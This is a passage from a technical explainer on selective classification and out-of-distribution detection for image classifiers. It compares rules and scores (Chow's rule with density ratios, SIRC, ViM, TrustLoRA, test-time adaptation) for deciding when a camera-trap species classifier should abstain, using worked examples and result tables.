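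$$c_{err}\left(1-\max_k P_{in}(k \mid x)\right) + c_{out}\,\frac{P_{out}(x)}{P_{in}(x)} > c_{in}$$

It should also abstain when $P_{in}(x)$ is zero. The fraction is a density ratio, which compares how common inputs like $x$ are among new classes versus known ones. If $c_{out}$ is zero, the rule reduces to Chow's. If $c_{err}$ is zero, it reduces to a threshold on the density ratio, which is pure OOD detection.

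Suppose the ecologists choose weights of 0.5 for a wrong answer on a known species, 0.4 for accepting a new species and 0.1 for abstaining on a known one. The class probability that the system needs before it answers then depends on the density ratio:

| Density ratio | Class probability needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 96% |
| Above 0.25 | The system always abstains |

A fixed threshold on softmax can't reproduce this table. At a density ratio of 0.3, the system should abstain even if it is certain which species the animal would be if it were a known one. Narasimhan and colleagues show that the largest softmax probability can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions here, and that the maximum logit can also fail, because neither contains information about $P_{out}$.

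The weights must also reflect the mix of inputs, because they multiply rates within each group. If the number of photographs of new species doubles and nothing else changes, $c_{out}$ should double relative to the other two weights. A team that knows how many photographs it can check, but not how much weight to give an abstention, can limit the number of abstentions instead. It then only has to choose the relative weight of the two kinds of mistake and adjust the one remaining parameter until the system stays within the limit.

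### Estimating the density ratio

The rule needs accurate class probabilities and an accurate density ratio. Softmax outputs are usually substituted for the class probabilities. The density ratio is harder to estimate because the developer doesn't know what the new classes will look like.

An existing detection score could replace the ratio, but most such scores are only meant to rank inputs. The combined rule adds the ratio to another quantity, so the ratio's size matters too. For example, doubling every value of a score does not affect its AUROC but changes which photographs the rule rejects.

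The other option uses unlabelled photographs from the place where the system will work. The developer trains a second output to tell these photographs from the training images, which gives an estimate of $P_{mix}(x)/P_{in}(x)$. If known classes make up a share $\pi$ of the unlabelled photographs, then

$$\frac{P_{mix}(x)}{P_{in}(x)} = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\frac{P_{out}(x)}{P_{in}(x)}$$

For photographs that certainly show a known class, the last term is zero, so the estimate equals $\pi$. Suppose the estimate averages 0.9 on these photographs. A photograph with an estimate of 1.1 then has a density ratio of (1.1 − 0.9)/0.1, or 2, and the ecologists' system should reject it.

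This calculation assumes that known species look the same in the unlabelled photographs as in training. At a new site, the second output could separate the two sets by vegetation alone, and the system would then treat every fox there as a probable new species.

### A combined score without density ratios

Xia and Bouganis combine two scores without estimating any densities. They keep softmax as the main score because detection scores often gain their advantage over it by scoring misclassified known images closer to correctly classified ones. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, this was the only reason the energy score separated known from new classes better than softmax did. It was no better at separating new classes from correct predictions.

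Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), takes a softmax score $S_1$ and a second score $S_2$ computed from the features:

$$C = -\left(S_1^{max} - S_1\right)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

They set $a$ three standard deviations below the average of $S_2$ on familiar images, and $b$ to one divided by that standard deviation. For an image with an average $S_2$, the second bracket is about 1.05, so the ranking follows softmax. For an image whose $S_2$ is five standard deviations below the average, the bracket is about 8.4. If that image has a softmax probability of 0.95, it scores −0.42, the same as an image with an average $S_2$ and a softmax probability of 0.60.

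Narasimhan and colleagues object that SIRC multiplies two quantities, whereas the optimal rule adds them. An image whose softmax probability is exactly 1 therefore gets SIRC's top score, however strange its features are. Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can make such images common.

The next table compares the methods on ImageNet. Half the test images came from new classes, and accepting one was penalised three times as heavily as mislabelling an image from a known class. The figures are areas under the resulting risk-coverage curve, so lower is better. The residual is the part of an image's features that lies outside the main patterns in the training features, and feature size is the sum of the features' absolute values.

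| New-class images | Softmax | SIRC with residual | Optimal rule with residual | Optimal rule with feature size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Scenes (Places) | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.219 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

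With the residual, the optimal rule was the best method on five of eight collections and worse than softmax on the other three. With feature size, it was worse than softmax on all eight. The rule is optimal only when its inputs are correct, and a poor substitute for the density ratio can make it worse than softmax. SIRC with the residual was never more than 0.002 worse than softmax, which makes it the safer choice for a developer who has no examples of new classes.

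Unlabelled photographs helped greatly when they included the new classes used in the test. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and scenes as the new ones, a mix containing 10% scenes reduced the area to 0.199, compared with 0.324 for the optimal rule with the residual and 0.333 for SIRC. When the mix contained random images instead and the test used house numbers, the area was 0.289, worse than the 0.205 the rule achieved without the mix.

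### Whether to refuse covariate-shifted inputs

SCOD divides inputs into known and new classes, which leaves open what to do with a fox at a new site. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute about this. One view is that a model should generalise to every covariate-shifted input and a detector should flag only new classes. On that view, rewarding a detector for flagging a fox in snow works against recognising the fox.

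Anthony and colleagues reject this view for high-risk uses such as medicine. A change in appearance can hide or distort the cues that a diagnosis depends on. The list of classes still applies, but the image no longer shows which one is correct. They want a system to refuse such images, because the model may be confident anyway and would be right only by coincidence.

The evidence comes from networks that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. The networks were trained on images without ink marks and tested on images with them. Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points with purple ink and 9 with black. These losses are serious, but they don't show that inked images are impossible to classify correctly, since a network trained on such images might recover much of the accuracy.

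Selective classification asks only whether the prediction is likely to be right, and by that test both general policies are too crude. Take the 200 photographs from the new site, of which the classifier mislabels 60. Suppose, as before, that 40 are too dark to tell a deer from a fox, and that it gets 20 of these right by luck. With a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.3 for an abstention, the results are:

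| Policy at the new site | Answers | Errors | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Refuse only the 40 dark photographs | 160 | 40 | 52 |

Selective classification can also accommodate the point about coincidence. Chow's rule is based on the chance of error, which is 50% for each of the 40 answers, so the system withholds them all, even though someone counting outcomes afterwards might regret losing the 20 lucky ones. An unanswerable image therefore needs no separate category, provided that the system correctly estimates how uncertain the answer is.

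Anthony and colleagues have the stronger case on that proviso. If a shift makes a network confidently wrong, its softmax score will not reveal the error, but a detector of unusual appearance might. Yet their main finding is that most of the 40 such detection methods they tested were worse at detecting ink and colour charts when the colour was unlike that of a skin lesion.

The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Only 22 images had red ink alone, but the pattern also appeared with hundreds of colour charts and persisted when the team digitally swapped the charts' colours. AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for methods based on hidden features and 1.5 points for methods based on the network's output. Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour changes lie along directions in which the training features already vary a lot, and many feature-based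 methods give those directions little weight.

The Mahalanobis score's ability to detect an ink colour was also only weakly correlated with how much that colour reduced accuracy (0.39 across four colours). Unusual appearance alone is therefore a poor reason to refuse an input, but a measure of it can still contribute to a confidence score if labelled examples show that it helps predict errors.

### Where a shifted classifier can be trusted

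Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, measured how well a score can identify the shifted inputs that a classifier handles well. They call the inputs that a system accepts its competence region. To define this region, they set the score threshold to accept 95% of familiar validation images, then applied that threshold to a domain the classifier had never seen. The study covered 32 such tasks, nine classifiers and nine scores.

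One of its six datasets consists of trail-camera photographs, and each test uses a different location as the unseen domain. The table gives medians over locations and classifiers. The gain is the accuracy on accepted photographs minus the accuracy on all photographs from the unseen location, in percentage points.

| Score | Gain | Compared with accuracy on familiar photographs | Coverage at the new location |
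|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training images | 32 | −8 | 37% |
| ViM | 28 | −13 | 41% |
| Maximum logit | 5 | −34 | 85% |
| Largest softmax probability | 4 | −38 | 85% |

The feature-based scores look far better here, but they also rejected most of the photographs. When Müller and colleagues compared ViM with the maximum logit at equal coverage, neither was clearly better on the trail cameras, so much of ViM's apparent advantage came from a threshold that was stricter at the new location. An ecologist could also raise the softmax threshold, but she couldn't tell from the familiar photographs how far to raise it.

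Six of the nine classifiers came from methods designed for robustness to new domains, including group DRO. None was consistently and significantly more accurate than an ordinary ERM network, either inside its competence region or without any rejection. This extends the results from DomainBed and WILDS. The robust methods did not make the accepted predictions more reliable, which could have been a reason to use them even without higher overall accuracy.

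Müller and colleagues also added unknown classes to 16 of the test domains, in proportions of up to 25%. The gain from rejecting inputs grew with the proportion, most of all for ViM. Softmax and the maximum logit were worse at excluding the unknown classes, so the choice of score matters more when new species are common.

To aim for a given accuracy, they used familiar data to estimate the chance of error at each score, then accepted inputs whose estimated chance of error was no higher than the classifier's usual error rate. With ViM, accuracy on accepted inputs usually matched accuracy on familiar data, but coverage was low. With the maximum logit, accuracy on accepted inputs was often lower than on familiar data, including on the trail cameras. They call the approach tentative because it still failed in some cases.

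### Training for both kinds of shift

Zhu and Zhang chose a score and also changed the network. Their method, TrustLoRA, is meant to accept correct predictions and reject all new-class inputs and any covariate-shifted inputs that the network mislabels. The two kinds of rejection can conflict. When they fine-tuned a network with outlier exposure to detect new classes, it became harder to identify the corrupted images that the network had mislabelled.

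TrustLoRA therefore trains a separate adapter for each aim. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to a layer, in the form of a product of two narrow matrices. One adapter learns from AugMix, a technique that teaches the network to give similar predictions for differently altered copies of an image. The other learns from outlier exposure. Zhu and Zhang then add the two corrections together:

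$$\tau = (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{cov} + \alpha\,\tau_{new}$$

A developer can change $\alpha$ without retraining, or remove the adapters to recover the original network. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked well, and Zhu and Zhang used 0.5 throughout. For a ResNet-18, the adapters contain about 2% as many weights as the network.

The next table gives AURC for a mixture of corrupted and new-class images, at the strongest of the three corruption levels in the main test.

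| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.123 | 0.279 |
| Adapter for new classes only | 0.101 | 0.259 |
| Adapter for covariate shift only | 0.068 | 0.178 |
| Both adapters (TrustLoRA) | 0.057 | 0.172 |

Most of the improvement came from the adapter for covariate shift. Some of that gain may reflect higher accuracy, which also lowers AURC. Replacing softmax with another score did not help. On the CIFAR-10 network with the covariate adapter, the maximum logit raised AURC from 0.068 to 0.071, and a nearest-neighbour score raised it to 0.082.

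TrustLoRA also beat SIRC on CIFAR-100, even when SIRC used the network with the covariate adapter (an AURC of 0.130 against 0.140 under mild corruption). It did not consistently beat joint training, which fine-tunes the whole network on both aims at once, although Zhu and Zhang report that separate adapters work better. The adapters had the lower AURC under mild corruption (0.130 against 0.139), but joint training had the lower AURC at the next corruption level (0.143 against 0.149). The case for adapters therefore rests more on training fewer parameters and being able to adjust or remove the adapters.

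### Adapting to new conditions while meeting new classes

A system can also adjust itself after deployment, using the unlabelled inputs it receives. One simple method, Tent, updates the network on each batch to make its predictions more confident. This often helps when conditions have changed, but if a batch contains a new species, the network also becomes more confident in its wrong labels for that species.

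Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested whether newer methods avoid this problem. They used severely corrupted images, half from known classes and half from new ones, and measured the share of known-class images labelled correctly and the share of new-class images rejected. For each method, they chose the threshold that gave the highest average of the two.

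The table shows results in percent for CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the new classes. Without adaptation, the network's accuracy was 81.7% and its AUROC was 77.9%.

| Method | Known classes correct, no threshold | Known classes correct, with threshold | New classes rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.3 | 70.2 | 59.8 | 70.0 |
| SoTTA | 86.3 | 73.0 | 44.0 | 68.1 |
| OSTTA | 85.1 | 69.4 | 65.2 | 74.5 |
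| UniEnt+ | 84.5 | 64.9 | 90.1 | 87.4 |

All four methods made the network more accurate, but only UniEnt+ also made it better at separating known from new classes. The other three made it worse at this. UniEnt+ estimates which inputs belong to new classes, then makes the network less confident about those and more confident about the rest. Rejecting 90% of new-class images still lowered its accuracy on known-class images by about 20 percentage points.

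Whether that is a good exchange depends on how common new classes are. Li and Shelhamer's average gives both groups equal weight. If only 10% of inputs belonged to new classes and the rates stayed the same, UniEnt+ would respond correctly to 67.4% of all inputs with its threshold and 76.0% without one. The threshold would then be worthwhile only if accepting a new species were considerably worse than losing a correct answer.

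Replacing softmax with sigmoid outputs also helped, raising Tent's AUROC from 70.0% to 83.0% while hardly changing its accuracy. Unlike softmax, a sigmoid output gives each class its own probability, so all of them can be low at once.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the methods were little better than guessing at detecting new classes, with no AUROC above 54% whether new classes made up 25%, 50% or 75% of each batch. Accuracy on known classes generally fell as that share grew, from 29.6% to 18.4% for a method called SAR. Li and Shelhamer say that every detection measure got worse too, but in their figures the AUROC of UniEnt, a close relative of UniEnt+, rose from 47.2% to 53.6%. SAR did much better on a vision transformer, with an accuracy of about 55% and an AUROC of around 70%. These results are a reason for a team considering adaptation to test it on its own network, with new classes in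 the batches.

### An order of work

The classifier comes first, because it limits how many correct answers any selector can accept and because retraining it changes every score. In Zhu and Zhang's experiments, making the network more robust to corruption helped more than switching to a different score. The ecologists should train carefully with ordinary methods, starting from a suitable pretrained network and, if possible, including some labelled photographs from the new site. They should then finalise the classifier before setting any thresholds.

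The ecologists can then add a selector. They can begin with the softmax probability and the logit margin, which take almost no compute, and set the threshold on labelled photographs from held-out sites. A combined score such as SIRC is worth keeping if, in a test that includes new species, it lowers the risk at the coverage they intend to use.

A separate flag for new classes is worth adding only if it changes what happens next. If every withheld photograph goes to the same ecologist, who will identify the animal anyway, the flag can do little more than reorder her queue. If someone sets traps when an invasive species is suspected, the team needs the flag. The flag should also run on photographs that the selector accepts, since the first example system accepted 30 of the 100 photographs of the new species.

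Most of the alarms from such a flag can be false. Suppose the team uses the distance to the nearest training images and sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar photographs. The system then flags 35 of the 700 familiar photographs. If it accepts only 37% of the 200 from the new site, as in Müller and colleagues' trail-camera results, it also flags 126 of those. Even if it caught all 100 photographs of the new species, 161 of its 261 alarms would be false. Setting the threshold on known species at held-out sites would reduce the false alarms, but the system would probably miss more of the new species.

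Finally, the ecologists should test each kind of input separately:

| Test photographs | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Known species, old cameras | Coverage, selective risk and false alarms |
| Known species, new sites | The same, for each site and for day and night |
| New species, old cameras | Share accepted and share flagged |
| New species, new sites | The same |

The last two rows need separate tests because the site, rather than the species, may trigger a flag. If the system flags most new species at new sites but few at old cameras, it is probably detecting unfamiliar backgrounds. The ecologists should repeat all four tests whenever the classifier changes, and at regular intervals if it adapts during use.
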